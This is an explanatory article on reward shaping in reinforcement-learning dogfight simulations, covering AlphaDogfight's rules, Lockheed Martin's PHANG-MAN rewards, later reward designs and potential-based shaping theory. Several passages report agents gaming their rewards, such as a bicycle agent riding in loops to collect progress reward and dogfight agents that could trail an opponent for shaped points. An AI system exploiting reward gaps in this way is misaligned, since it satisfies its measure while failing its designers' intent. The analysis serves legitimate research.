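# Reward shaping and simulator exploitation in reinforcement-learning air combat research

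## How a dogfight is set up as a learning problem

A dogfight is a close-range battle between fighter aircraft in which each pilot manoeuvres to aim a gun at the other. Since the late 2010s, researchers in universities, defence laboratories and aerospace companies have used reinforcement learning to train computer programs to fight such battles in simulation. The program receives a numerical reward after it acts, and over many thousands of simulated fights it comes to favour the actions that earned more. An untrained program scores too few kills to learn much from them, so designers usually add smaller rewards for intermediate steps, such as pointing the aircraft at the opponent, a practice called reward shaping.

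The reward is an imperfect measure of what the designers want, and the simulator is an imperfect model of a real aircraft. A program can therefore earn a high reward without fighting as its designers intended, by using a gap in the reward, the rules or the simulator. This behaviour is called an exploit. Whether a gap exists often depends on routine details of the set-up, such as how often the program acts, what counts as a hit and when a fight ends.

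### One simulated engagement

Much of the public detail comes from the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran in 2019 and 2020 ahead of a larger programme on autonomous air combat. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe the simulation that their institution, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), built for the eight competing teams. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023) describe their own entry, the Lockheed Martin agent that finished second.

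An engagement starts with two F-16s in flight, separated by some distance and angle. The learning program, called the *agent*, flies one of them. Fifty times per simulated second, it receives an *observation*, a list of numbers that gives its own position, velocity, attitude, fuel and thrust, and the opponent's position, velocity and attitude. It responds with an *action*, four numbers that set the aileron, elevator and rudder (which roll, pitch and yaw the aircraft) and the throttle. A *flight dynamics model*, the equations and data that describe how an aircraft responds to its controls, then moves both aircraft forward by a fiftieth of a second. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps observations to actions. An *episode* is one whole fight, from the starting positions to a kill, a crash or the time limit.

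At each step the agent also receives a reward, which may be zero or negative. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected *return*, the sum of rewards over the episode with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight a reward loses with each step of delay, so its effect over time depends on how often the agent makes decisions. Pope and colleagues used 0.99 at 50 steps per second, so a reward one second away keeps about 61% of its weight (0.99 to the power 50), and a reward ten seconds away keeps less than 1%. Their agent also had an upper-level policy, which chose among three lower-level ones ten times per second with the same γ. For that policy, a reward ten seconds away keeps 37% of its weight.

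Formally, this arrangement is a Markov decision process. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) lists its five parts as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the present state and action), a reward function and a discount factor. When only one side is learning, the opponent is part of the transition function. Changing the opponent therefore changes the problem, and a policy may do well only against the kind of opponent it trained on.

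Designers therefore vary the opponents. APL relied on *self-play*, in which an agent trains against current or earlier copies of itself. Once the newest agent won often enough against a store of older versions, the software added a copy of it to the store. Lockheed Martin's team used thirty different opponents as well as self-play, and matched its agent more often against the ones it did worse against.

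### The geometry of a gun fight

Four quantities describe most of what matters between the two aircraft. The *track angle*, which many papers call the antenna train angle, is the angle between the agent's nose and the opponent. It is 0° when the agent points straight at the opponent and 180° when the opponent is directly behind. The *adverse angle* is the angle between the opponent's tail and the agent, and it is 0° when the agent is directly behind the opponent. *Range* is the distance between the aircraft, and *closure rate* is how fast that distance shrinks.

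The track angle and adverse angle have to be read together, because the agent has a shot without exposing itself to one only when both are near zero. When two aircraft meet head-on, each has a track angle of 0° and an adverse angle of 180°, and each can shoot the other. An agent with an opponent on its tail has 180° for both. When two aircraft fly directly away from each other, each has an adverse angle of 0°, which looks ideal on its own, but a track angle of 180°, so neither has a shot.

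An aircraft behind its opponent can still lose its advantage by closing too fast, flying past and ending up in front. Pilots use the term *control zone* for the area from which, according to DeMay and colleagues, a pilot can counter any defensive manoeuvre and keep the controlling position. Pope and colleagues, drawing on a US Navy training text, describe it as roughly a cone projecting from the opponent's tail, 20° wide at 2,000 ft and 40° wide at 4,000 ft.

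### The AlphaDogfight rules

APL extended an existing single-aircraft learning environment to hold several F-16s. The environment runs on JSBSim, an open-source flight dynamics model that computes motion in six degrees of freedom, three of position and three of rotation. The agent's four control inputs go to the simulated F-16's flight control system, much as a pilot's would.

Each aircraft has a health score, and a side wins when the other's health reaches zero. Gunfire reduces health gradually. An aircraft that drops below 1,000 ft, the *hard deck*, loses at once. A fight that lasts 300 seconds (15,000 decisions per agent) ends in a draw.

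The gun has no trigger. The simulator takes health from an aircraft whenever it lies inside the opponent's *weapon engagement zone*, a cone with a 2° aperture that extends from the nose and counts only between 500 and 3,000 ft. The cone is narrow: about 17 ft across at its near end and 105 ft at its far end. Inside it, damage per second depends on the range d in feet and nothing else:

$$D = \frac{3000 - d}{2500}$$

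| Range | Damage per second | Damage per step (1/50 s) | Time to destroy, if full health is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ft | 1.0 | 0.020 | 1 s |
| 1,500 ft | 0.6 | 0.012 | 1.7 s |
| 2,500 ft | 0.2 | 0.004 | 5 s |

The damage rate is highest at 500 ft and falls smoothly to zero at 3,000 ft. Below 500 ft, it drops abruptly to zero.

These numbers are design choices, and other groups have chosen differently. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) also uses JSBSim, but its gun reaches 3.5 km (about 11,500 ft) across an angle of 8°, and an aircraft inside that zone has an 80% chance of being destroyed at every step. Aircraft do not lose health gradually in this setup, and at 100 steps per second, almost none survive 0.03 seconds in the zone.

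The action can differ just as much. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) presents an open simulator for missile combat beyond visual range. Every 0.4 seconds, the policy chooses changes in heading, altitude and speed and decides whether to fire. Conventional flight controllers, tuned for each type of aircraft, turn those choices into stick and throttle movements. The policy therefore doesn't have to learn to keep the aircraft stable, and it has less opportunity to move the control surfaces in strange ways.

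### Why an untrained agent may never find the reward

The only reward in the AlphaDogfight environment reflects damage to the opponent, so an agent earns nothing for flying smoothly or getting close. A reward that arrives only with rare events, such as damage, a kill or a loss, is called *sparse*.

The reward is very sparse. If an aircraft's nose pointed in a random direction, the opponent would lie within 1° of it about once in 13,000 tries, and the range would still have to be right. This figure is only a rough guide, because a real flight path is not a series of independent random directions. But an untrained policy's control inputs are more or less random and don't tend to hold the nose on a moving target. Pope and colleagues note that the agent may therefore never receive a reward signal and so never learn the task. Even if the agent stumbles into a shot after ten seconds of turning,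 discounting with γ at 0.99 per step gives the turn that set up the shot almost no credit.

Waiting for an agent to succeed by luck also takes a lot of computing time. JSBSim is slow enough that running the simulation, rather than training the networks, limited how fast Lockheed Martin's team could train its agents. The team's lower-level policies each took up to a month to reach their best performance on a machine with 64 processors and eight graphics cards.

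Designers have two main ways around the problem, reward shaping and curriculum learning, and the two AlphaDogfight accounts lean towards different ones. Lockheed Martin's team shaped the reward heavily with advice from pilots, both to speed up learning and to control what each policy specialised in. It also started its two gunnery policies with one aircraft already in the other's cone, and gave both aircraft ten times the normal health so that the shooting would last longer. DeMay and colleagues are warier of shaping. They think it tends to reward behaviour that is unintended or against the spirit of the game, and that it limits what the agent can discover because the developer has already written part of the solution. APL preferred to combine self-play with curriculum learning, in which the agent masters an easier task first and moves towards the real one in stages, and they say a good curriculum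 can make shaping unnecessary. Someone still has to design the stages, so both methods rely on human judgement about what leads to a win. But a curriculum ends with the agent training on the real game, whereas a shaping term stays in the reward unless somebody removes it.

Sparse terminal outcomes remain a difficulty despite better software. In August 2026, Sun and Tan still named them among the field's central challenges.

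### From pursuit games to deep reinforcement learning

In air combat research, hand-made scores for a good position are much older than reinforcement learning. The mathematical study of pursuit contests goes back to Rufus Isaacs at the RAND Corporation, whose *Games of Pursuit* of November 1951 sketched a theory of two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games* tells that history. Exact solutions needed far too much computation for a live fight, so programmers used rules of thumb. RAND's simulation of the early 1970s, documented in *TACTICS II* (Spicer and Martin, 1972), steered each aircraft towards a point behind or beside its opponent and above or below it.

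NASA's Adaptive Maneuvering Logic, described in *An Adaptive Maneuvering Logic Computer Program* (Burgin, Fogel and Phelps, 1975), went further. At each decision point, the program extrapolated the opponent's flight path and predicted where its own aircraft would be after each of several trial manoeuvres. It then checked each prediction against a list of conditions, such as whether its aircraft would be behind the opponent and whether the opponent could see it. Each condition met added a weight that the user had set in advance, and the program flew the manoeuvre with the highest total. It won most of its engagements against experienced fighter pilots.

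Those weighted questions work much like a shaped reward. NASA's program looked one manoeuvre ahead and picked the option with the best score from a fixed menu. A reinforcement-learning agent searches for whatever behaviour collects the most score over an entire fight, including behaviour that nobody listed in advance, so a poorly chosen weight can do more damage.

NASA also compared two versions of its computer opponent, one with a very complete aerodynamic model and one with little more than lift, drag and thrust. *Computer-automated opponent for manned air-to-air combat simulations* reports that both competed extremely well against highly trained pilots. Beating people in a simulator is therefore weak evidence that the simulator models flight accurately.

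Air combat research moved from fixed rules to learned ones through approximate dynamic programming, which estimates the long-run value of each situation and derives a policy from the estimates. An MIT project, *Real-time maneuvering decisions for autonomous air combat*, learned a manoeuvring policy this way and flew it indoors on very small unmanned aircraft. Deep reinforcement learning uses large neural networks in place of such estimates, and its arrival is reflected in the number of publications. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat*, Pierron and Lahire (2026) found 3 works from 2017, 48 from 2023 and 38 from 2024 on Google Scholar with both "reinforcement learning" and "air combat" in the title.

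Both civilian and military researchers wrote those papers. In the United States, DARPA's eight teams included Lockheed Martin, the Georgia Tech Research Institute and the small firm Heron Systems. Sun and Tan work at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and at China's Air Force Engineering University. Selmonaj and colleagues come from a Swiss AI institute and the research arm of the Swiss defence procurement office. Pierron and Lahire come from a French engineering school and the aircraft maker Dassault, and Gorton and colleagues work at Norway's defence research establishment.

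The research groups have different purposes and would count different things as failures. The Norwegian group wants simulated opponents for pilot training, which are useful only if they behave like human adversaries. A policy for an unmanned fighter only has to win, so an odd but effective tactic might improve it, even though the same tactic would spoil a training opponent. Outsiders can seldom check for such tactics because only six of the 22 studies that Pierron and Lahire tabulate have public code.

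### Faults in the reward, the rules and the simulator

An exploit can enter at three places, and each calls for a different repair.

The reward is faulty when an agent can get a high return without succeeding under the rules. For example, a designer might give the agent a small reward for every step it spends behind its opponent. If those rewards add up to more than the reward for a kill, the agent gets the highest return by trailing the other aircraft until time runs out. The outcome is correctly a draw under the rules and the physics is sound, so only the reward needs changing.

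When the rules of a simulated dogfight are faulty, a policy can win within them in a way that would be of little use in real combat. The AlphaDogfight damage formula ignores ammunition limits and the time a shell takes to reach its target. A policy that wins with a shot no real gun could make is still optimizing its reward correctly. Bringing the reward closer to the official score would only reinforce this behavior, because the fault is in the score itself.

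A simulator has a fault when its simulated aircraft, sensors or weapons behave in ways real ones would not. Faults in NASA's program were documented long before any agent learned from it. The thesis *Improvements to the adaptive maneuvering logic program* describes removing programming bugs found over the years and completely replacing the equations of motion, which also eliminated a defect known as the over-the-top problem.

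Some features could be classed as part of either the rules or the simulator. AlphaDogfight agents received the opponent's exact position and velocity with no sensor noise, which DeMay and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. Although the organisers chose this, it fits better with the simulator, because fixing it would mean modelling a radar, not redefining a win. The gun cone is a crude weapon model, but it fits better with the rules because it determines who has won.

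In the AlphaDogfight final, Lockheed Martin's agent tended to break off its attack inside 800 ft to gain a better position for the next pass, while its opponent kept shooting. Pope and colleagues suspect the agent learned this because they trained it with ten times the normal health, which made fights last long enough for the next pass to matter. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by retraining the agent with normal health.

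## What goes into a shaped dogfight reward

The most detailed public example of a shaped dogfight reward is the one used for Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight agent, PHANG-MAN (Policy Hierarchy for Adaptive Novel Generation of MANeuvers). Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) explain the purpose of each part of the reward in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat*. Their later journal article gives test results for thirteen versions of the agent, which provide some evidence on whether the added parts helped.

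### Seven terms in place of one score

The competition software's built-in reward was the area under the curve of damage to the opponent over a 300-second fight, so earlier damage counted for more. An agent that lost its own aircraft received nothing. Because this reward is sparse, Lockheed Martin's team trained its low-level policies on sums of hand-made terms, which the simulator could compute at every step from the positions and speeds of the two aircraft.

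| Term | When the agent gains or loses | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Relative position | Gains when it is behind the opponent with its nose on it; loses when the opponent has that position on the agent | Getting onto the opponent's tail |
| Track angle | Loses whenever its nose is off the opponent, wherever the two aircraft are | Pointing at the opponent |
| Closure | Gains by closing the distance in pursuit; loses if the distance shrinks while it is the one pursued | Catching up, or getting away |
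| Gun hits given | Gains when the opponent is within a small angle of its nose and in range | Shooting |
| Gun hits taken | Loses when the opponent has the agent in that position | Evading |
| Hard deck | Loses when it flies below a minimum altitude | Staying clear of the ground |
| Too close | Loses inside a minimum distance, for some adverse angles only | Not overshooting in a pursuit |

The two gun terms are close to the official score. The other five reflect the designers' opinions about good flying, and some of them only make sense in combination. An agent trained only on the relative-position term could collect its reward while far behind the opponent, well out of gun range. The closure term rewards it for getting nearer, and the too-close penalty discourages it from getting so near that it flies past.

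The relative-position and track-angle terms lead to different tactics, although they look similar. The relative-position term depends on both the track angle and the adverse angle, and it can be positive or negative. The track-angle term does not depend on which way the opponent is facing. It is a penalty that an agent can reduce to zero by pointing straight at the other aircraft, but it never becomes positive.

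Because the team added the terms together, their relative sizes determine which trade-offs the agent makes. If a bad position loses the agent one point per step and a hit earns three, the agent will accept a bad position for one or two steps to get a hit. A designer who chose each term separately may not notice having created this preference.

The journal article also gives the terms as formulas, two of which appear to have the wrong sign. As written, one would reward the agent for being shot, and the other would penalise it for staying more than 800 ft from the opponent. The descriptions in words show that the team meant the opposite in both cases.

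Retired fighter pilots helped design the more elaborate rewards and reviewed playbacks of the agent's fights, and the team adjusted the terms based on their comments. The too-close penalty looks like the kind of change such a review would produce. The team's first policy for pursuing from behind lacked it, and the next version had it. A pilot can spot an overshoot in a playback immediately, but a graph of average return would not show it. A penalty in the final reward shows only that the designers were worried about overshooting, and is weaker evidence of how often an agent did it.

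### Three policies from two recipes

PHANG-MAN's three low-level policies shared one network design. They differed in their rewards and in the positions from which their training fights began.

The *control-zone policy* tries to reach and hold the control zone behind the opponent. Its reward is

$$R_{\text{CZ}} = R_{\text{position}} + R_{\text{closure}} + R_{\text{hits given}} + R_{\text{hits taken}} + R_{\text{deck}} + R_{\text{too close}}$$

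It also had the most varied training. Half of its fights began from random positions, attitudes and speeds, and the other half with one aircraft already in the other's gun cone. The team biased a quarter of the starts towards low altitude, which gave the policy practice near the hard deck.

The *aggressive shooter* and the *conservative shooter* share a shorter recipe:

$$R_{\text{shooter}} = R_{\text{track}} + R_{\text{hits given}} + R_{\text{hits taken}} + R_{\text{deck}}$$

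This recipe has no term for being behind the opponent. The two shooters differ in how their gun terms change with distance. The aggressive shooter earns more for a hit at closer range, as in the official damage formula. The conservative shooter earns 3 for a hit at any range in the zone and loses 3 when it is hit.

That one difference changed how the two policies attacked and defended. The aggressive shooter often took the shots that did the most damage, from the side or head-on, and left itself open to a counterattack. In defence it worked hardest to avoid close hits and put less effort into avoiding distant ones. The conservative shooter tried to keep a scoring position even when each hit did little damage. It evaded distant fire as hard as close fire, so Pope and colleagues describe it as the more aggressive evader.

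A flat gun reward can drift far from the official score. Under the official damage formula, killing an opponent with normal health takes one second at 500 ft and five seconds at 2,500 ft. At 3 points per step, the conservative shooter therefore gets 150 points for the faster kill and 750 for the slower one. Discounting at 0.99 per step narrows the gap to about 119 against 276, but the slower kill is still worth more than twice as much for the same result.

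With the tenfold health that the team used in training, the two kills take 10 and 50 seconds. Discounting makes almost everything after the first few seconds worthless, so both kills are worth close to the maximum of 300. On those figures, the conservative shooter's reward barely depended on how quickly it killed. This assumes an idealised case in which the shooter never loses its aim, whereas a real fight would favour whichever range was easier to hold.

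A reward for finishing off the opponent would have changed that calculation, but the agent had none. Its reward did not depend on how much health the opponent had left, and its policies did not receive that information as an input. They therefore could not distinguish an opponent one hit from defeat from an undamaged one. Pope and colleagues think they inadvertently trained the agent to give away near victories.

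The AlphaDogfight final offers some support. PHANG-MAN scored 7% more shots than the winner, but from farther away on average, so each did less damage. A policy that values near and far hits alike would produce that pattern, though the conservative shooter was only one of three policies the agent could have been using. The team attributed the agent's habit of breaking off attacks inside 800 ft to the inflated health, but the too-close penalty, which had the same 800 ft threshold, could also explain it. The match may be a coincidence, because the team meant that penalty for pursuit from behind and the exchanges in the final were mostly nose to nose.

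### The same head-on pass under two rewards

Suppose two aircraft meet head-on, 1,500 ft apart, each with its nose exactly on the other (track angle 0°, adverse angle 180°).

For the control-zone policy, the relative-position term is about −1 because the agent is pointing at the opponent but is as far from the opponent's tail as it can be. Each step in this position subtracts about one point, before counting any hits, and the agent stops the loss by turning away and working round behind the opponent.

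For the conservative shooter, the pointing term is 0, which is its maximum. The shooter gains 3 for hitting and loses 3 for being hit, so the total is also 0. Turning away lowers the total because the pointing term becomes negative and the shooter no longer gains 3 for hitting, while the opponent may still be landing hits that subtract 3 each. If the agent can hold its aim slightly longer than the opponent, the total becomes positive.

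The two rewards teach opposite behaviour in the same situation, and only the shooters learn to attack from the front. PHANG-MAN attacked this way in its public 5–0 win over an Air Force instructor pilot, taking aggressive shots from head-on and from the side. It also used the pilot's mistakes to take over the control zone.

### The selector

The upper-level policy, which Pope and colleagues call the *policy selector*, chose among these three. The team froze the low-level policies before training the selector so that they would not change while it learned to use them.

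Each of PHANG-MAN's low-level policies could fight a whole engagement alone, whereas in some hierarchies each policy performs only one part of the task. The selector chose which policy's reward trade-offs to follow for the next tenth of a second. The control-zone policy tended to avoid head-on passes, while a shooter policy would accept taking hits in order to land them.

The selector's reward resembled the official damage formula. Because that reward is sparse, the team added another at every step for pointing at the opponent. In one recorded fight against the conservative shooter, the selector started with a better angle than its opponent and improved it while closing in. It overshot once, about ten seconds into the fight, but recovered, landed sustained hits between about 22 and 26 seconds, and then won.

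The selector used the low-level policies in clearly different proportions against a copy of itself than against an aircraft that manoeuvred at random. Pope and colleagues report that it matched or beat the best low-level policy against any single opponent, and did much better than any one policy across several opponents. Part of the design's value therefore came from having several imperfect rewards to switch between, so the team did not have to find one that worked in every situation.

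### Did the selector's extra terms help?

The team tested each version of the hierarchical agent in 300 games, 100 each against the first version of the agent, the conservative shooter and the aggressive shooter. They submitted version 9b to the competition. Version 10 kept only the gun terms in the selector's reward, and versions 11a and 11b restored the pointing and hard-deck terms.

| Version | Selector's reward | Wins | Draws | Losses | Wins minus losses |
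|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9b | Full shaped reward | 191 | 52 | 57 | 134 |
| 10 | Gun terms only | 150 | 91 | 59 | 91 |
| 11a | Pointing and deck terms restored | 179 | 61 | 60 | 119 |
| 11b | Pointing and deck terms restored | 184 | 58 | 58 | 126 |

Version 10 lost about as often as the other versions but drew much more often. The difference was largest against the conservative shooter, where version 10 won 38 games and version 9b won 62, with 26 losses each. Few of any version's losses came from the hard deck. These results are consistent with the pointing term helping the selector turn reasonable positions into kills but doing little for its defence.

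However, the comparison is confounded by differences in training. The control-zone policy inside version 9b had three weeks of training, while the one inside versions 10, 11a and 11b had four. Versions 11a and 11b also began 40% of their training fights from the competition's starting positions, instead of 25%, and fewer from random ones. They may have recovered because of the restored terms, the more relevant practice or both.

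Chance also affects these totals. If the games were independent, each total in the last column would have a standard error of about 14, and the difference between two totals would have one of about 19. The 43 points between versions 9b and 10 are a little more than two standard errors, while the 28 and 35 points that separate version 10 from 11a and 11b are less than two. Training adds more variation. Version 9a, which differed from 9b only in having one day less of training, scored 116, so the extra day appeared to add 18 points, though chance could explain the difference.

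The results are modest evidence that shaping helped the selector. They don't show how an unshaped agent would have done, because Version 10 chose among three heavily shaped policies and its gun terms were the team's own rather than the official score. All three opponents came from the same team, and two were policies the selector could choose to fly, so a gain against them might not carry over to unfamiliar opponents.

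### Rewards in 2025 and 2026

Several recent designs have the same overall form as PHANG-MAN's, with a large reward for the outcome and smaller ones for geometry and safety. The closest successor comes from Selmonaj and colleagues, who also train three low-level policies, called engage, attack and defend, under a commander that picks between them. Their engage policy receives this reward at each step:

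$$r = 0.05\sqrt{b_\theta\, b_\phi\, b_\rho\, b_d} \; - \; 0.1\ \text{per shot} \; - \; 5\ \text{for a crash or loss}$$

$$b_\theta = e^{-(\theta/10^\circ)^2}, \qquad b_\phi = e^{-(\phi/10^\circ)^4}, \qquad b_\rho = e^{-(\rho/25^\circ)^2}$$

Here θ is the track angle, φ is the adverse angle and ρ is the roll angle. The paper calls φ the antenna train angle but uses it to measure how far the agent is from the enemy's tail. The distance factor, $b_d$, is 1 within the gun's range of 3.5 km and decreases beyond it.

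These factors are multiplied, unlike PHANG-MAN's terms, which are added, so a good value of one cannot make up for a bad value of another. With everything else perfect, an agent 10° off the opponent's tail keeps 61% of the positional reward, and an agent 20° off keeps about 0.03%. Further off, the reward is nearly as sparse as a reward for kills and gives the agent practically no guidance on how to come back. The group's curriculum, which starts with an easy opponent flying to random points, presumably helps the agent find the narrow region where the reward is noticeable.

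For the attack policy, Selmonaj and colleagues drop the adverse-angle factor from the positional reward and put the preference for attacking from behind into the reward for a kill:

$$r_{\text{kill}} = 5.5 + 4.5\cos\phi$$

A kill earns 10 points from directly behind, 5.5 from the side, and 1 from head-on. Losing the aircraft loses 5, and together these values imply how much risk the policy should accept. If every exchange ends with exactly one aircraft destroyed, and the smaller terms are ignored, the policy must win five out of six head-on exchanges to break even, but only one in three from behind. PHANG-MAN's conservative shooter gains 3 points for each hit it lands and loses 3 for each hit it takes, so it breaks even from any direction when the two are equal in number.

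The positional reward is small, but it can still affect which tactic is best. At 100 steps per second and with the paper's discount factor of 0.995, an endless perfect pursuit is worth 0.05 / 0.005 = 10, as much as the best kill.

The defend policy's main reward term avoids this problem. It is the change in distance from the opponent at each step, divided by the size of the map, so the policy gets nothing from it for simply staying far away. The commander has the simplest reward, which is between 1 and 5 for a kill, depending on the angle, and −5 for a crash or loss. It is rewarded only for these outcomes, whereas PHANG-MAN's selector was rewarded at every step for pointing.

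In missile combat, the formulas are often simpler. Li, Liu and Gao (2026), in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, use

$$r = 0.3\, r_{\text{result}} + 0.4\left(1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}\right)e^{-d/D_{\max}} - 0.3\, m\, e^{-d_m/D_{\text{safe}}}$$

The result is +1,000 for a win, −1,000 for a defeat and 0 otherwise, and the agent receives it only at the end. The middle term rewards the agent for pointing at the nearest enemy at close range, where θ is in radians, d is the distance to that enemy and $D_{\max}$ is a scale for engagement range. The last term applies when a missile is approaching (m = 1, otherwise 0) and grows as the missile's distance $d_m$ shrinks.

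A win is worth 300 after weighting and the pointing term at most 0.4 per step, so it would take at least 750 steps of perfect pointing to match a win, before discounting. The result therefore dominates the reward at the end of a fight. The balance is less obvious during the fight, when an approaching missile subtracts at most 0.3 per step, less than the maximum for pointing at a close enemy. In the extreme case, an agent flying straight at its opponent with a missile about to hit it still receives a positive reward for that step, and only the defeat that follows discourages this. Li and colleagues chose the weights empirically and kept them fixed in all their experiments.

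Four months later, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), a group with some of the same members, reused the pointing and missile terms in *DRG-MAPPO*. They added rewards for individual kills and deaths, which the whole team shares, and a penalty for leaving the combat area. They gave no explicit reward for cooperation, such as several aircraft attacking the same target, and said this avoided "reward over-engineering". But they added a separate training task that steers the agents towards priority targets, so some of the designers' knowledge of tactics enters the training through that task instead of the reward.

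These designs disagree about the head-on pass as much as PHANG-MAN's own policies did:

| Reward term | Directly behind, nose on the opponent | Head-on, nose on the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| PHANG-MAN control zone, relative position | Positive | About −1 |
| PHANG-MAN shooters, track angle | 0 (maximum) | 0 (maximum) |
| Selmonaj and colleagues, engage, position | 0.05 (maximum) | Practically 0 |
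| Selmonaj and colleagues, attack, kill | 10 | 1 |
| Li and colleagues, pointing at very close range | 0.4 (maximum) | 0.4 (maximum) |

A reward that ignores the opponent's heading is easier to justify in missile combat, where the agent does not have to be behind the opponent to shoot. But the reward itself still does not distinguish attacking an unaware enemy from flying at one that is about to fire.

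Designers now reward the kill itself more often than they did in 2020; PHANG-MAN's reward terms left it out. They have also added penalties for using up weapons. In *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation*, Jung, Son and colleagues (2026) train an F-16 agent with five missiles and five countermeasures per fight. The agent receives a reward for destroying the opponent and smaller ones for holding a good position behind it. It is penalized for being shot down or crashing, and for each missile or countermeasure it uses. The gun in their simulator follows the firing envelope that Pope and colleagues published.

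Shared software has made reward terms easier to switch on or off and inspect. Cao (2025) describes the standard terms in the Light Aircraft Game, an open simulator on which Jung and colleagues built theirs. The agent loses up to 1 point for flying too low and slow, and up to 1 more for dropping below a danger altitude. It earns a positional reward that multiplies orientation by range. It also gains 200 points for a kill and loses 200 for being shot down or crashing. In Sun and Tan's simulator, users set a weight for each term and can turn a term off by setting its weight to zero. The software can also report what each term contributed, so a researcher can see whether an agent's return came from missile hits or from good geometry, whereas PHANG-MAN's reviewers had to judge much of this from playbacks.

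As in PHANG-MAN, pointing and range are at the centre of the reward, and people choose the weights. Tests that remove one reward term at a time are still hard to find. The ablations by Jung and colleagues remove parts of the learning algorithm but leave the reward unchanged. Selmonaj and colleagues compare their hierarchy with a single policy that won none of its three-against-three fights, but that policy also lacked the curriculum and the pre-trained manoeuvres, so the result is weak evidence about the reward's effect.

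Some researchers do without most of these terms. *Rethinking Ratio-Based Trust Regions for Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents AeroJAX, a fast air combat simulator with simplified flight dynamics. It rewards agents only for killing enemies and winning, and penalizes them only for the deaths of allies. Research on drone racing gives some support for this approach. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) found that agents trained against each other on a sparse reward won 91% of their simulated races on average, more than agents with dense rewards. The advantage appears to come from competition, because agents trained alone on a sparse reward seldom beat those with dense rewards.

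## When added rewards change the best tactic

A shaped reward can speed up learning, but it can also change which tactic earns the most. In an early example from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent on a simulated bicycle for progress towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly, because it gained whenever it approached the goal and lost nothing when it rode away. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell traced well-known bugs of this kind to the form of the added reward and identified a form that never changes the best policy.

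### Potential-based shaping

The designer first gives every state of the fight a score, called its *potential* and written Φ. The potential might be 10 when the agent is behind its opponent and 0 everywhere else. The shaping reward for a step from state s to state s′ is then the discounted change in potential:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng and colleagues proved that adding F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Φ assigns a value to each state, s and s′ are the states before and after an action, and γ must be the same discount factor that the agent trains with. For example, suppose Φ is 10 when the agent is behind its opponent and 0 otherwise. Getting behind the opponent then adds about 10 to the reward and losing the position subtracts 10, so the agent gains nothing by repeatedly taking and losing the position.

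Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof for episodes that end after N steps. Adding up the discounted shaping rewards along any path gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the two ends appears twice with the same discount, added when the agent enters the state and subtracted when it leaves, so the two terms cancel. The starting potential doesn't depend on what the agent does next, so subtracting it from every return can't change which policy is best. If the episode never ends and the potential is bounded, the term for the latest state shrinks to zero, which completes the proof.

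Dogfights end, and the final state depends on how the agent flew. The proof therefore also requires the potential to be zero in whatever state the episode ends. Grześ shows what can happen otherwise, using an example in which the agent chooses between two final states. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With γ close to 1, the shaped rewards for entering them are about 110 and 1,000, so the agent learns to choose the second.

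Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the condition also covers time limits. Suppose a designer sets the potential to zero after a kill but not when a fight times out. An agent behind its opponent at the final step then keeps its 10 points, so a draw from that position is worth 10 more than the designer intended. With γ at 0.99 and 50 steps per second, discounting makes this bonus negligible at the start of a 300-second fight, but one second before the end it still has 61% of its weight.

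Setting the potential to zero at a kill doesn't reduce the advantage of killing, though it can look like a penalty. An agent behind its opponent, where the potential is 10, receives 50 for the kill and loses 10 in shaping reward, which leaves 40. If it stays there without shooting, it receives 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1 per step, for a discounted total of −10 if it stays forever. The kill is therefore better by 50, the same as without shaping.

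Potential-based shaping doesn't change the best policy, so any benefit must come during learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped one whose initial value estimates already include the potential. The potential is therefore a first guess about which situations are good, which the learner can correct through experience.

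### When both aircraft are learning

The original theorem covers one learner in a fixed environment, including training against a scripted or frozen opponent. In self-play, the best tactic depends on what the other side does, so the usual equivalent of an optimal policy is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy.

*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extends the theorem to games with several players. The proof holds the other players' policies fixed and applies the same cancelling sum to each player in turn. Potential-based shaping therefore neither creates nor removes equilibria. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) allows each player its own potential, provided that it is zero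 in final states. The paper also proves a converse, that any shaping reward of another form changes the equilibria of at least one game.

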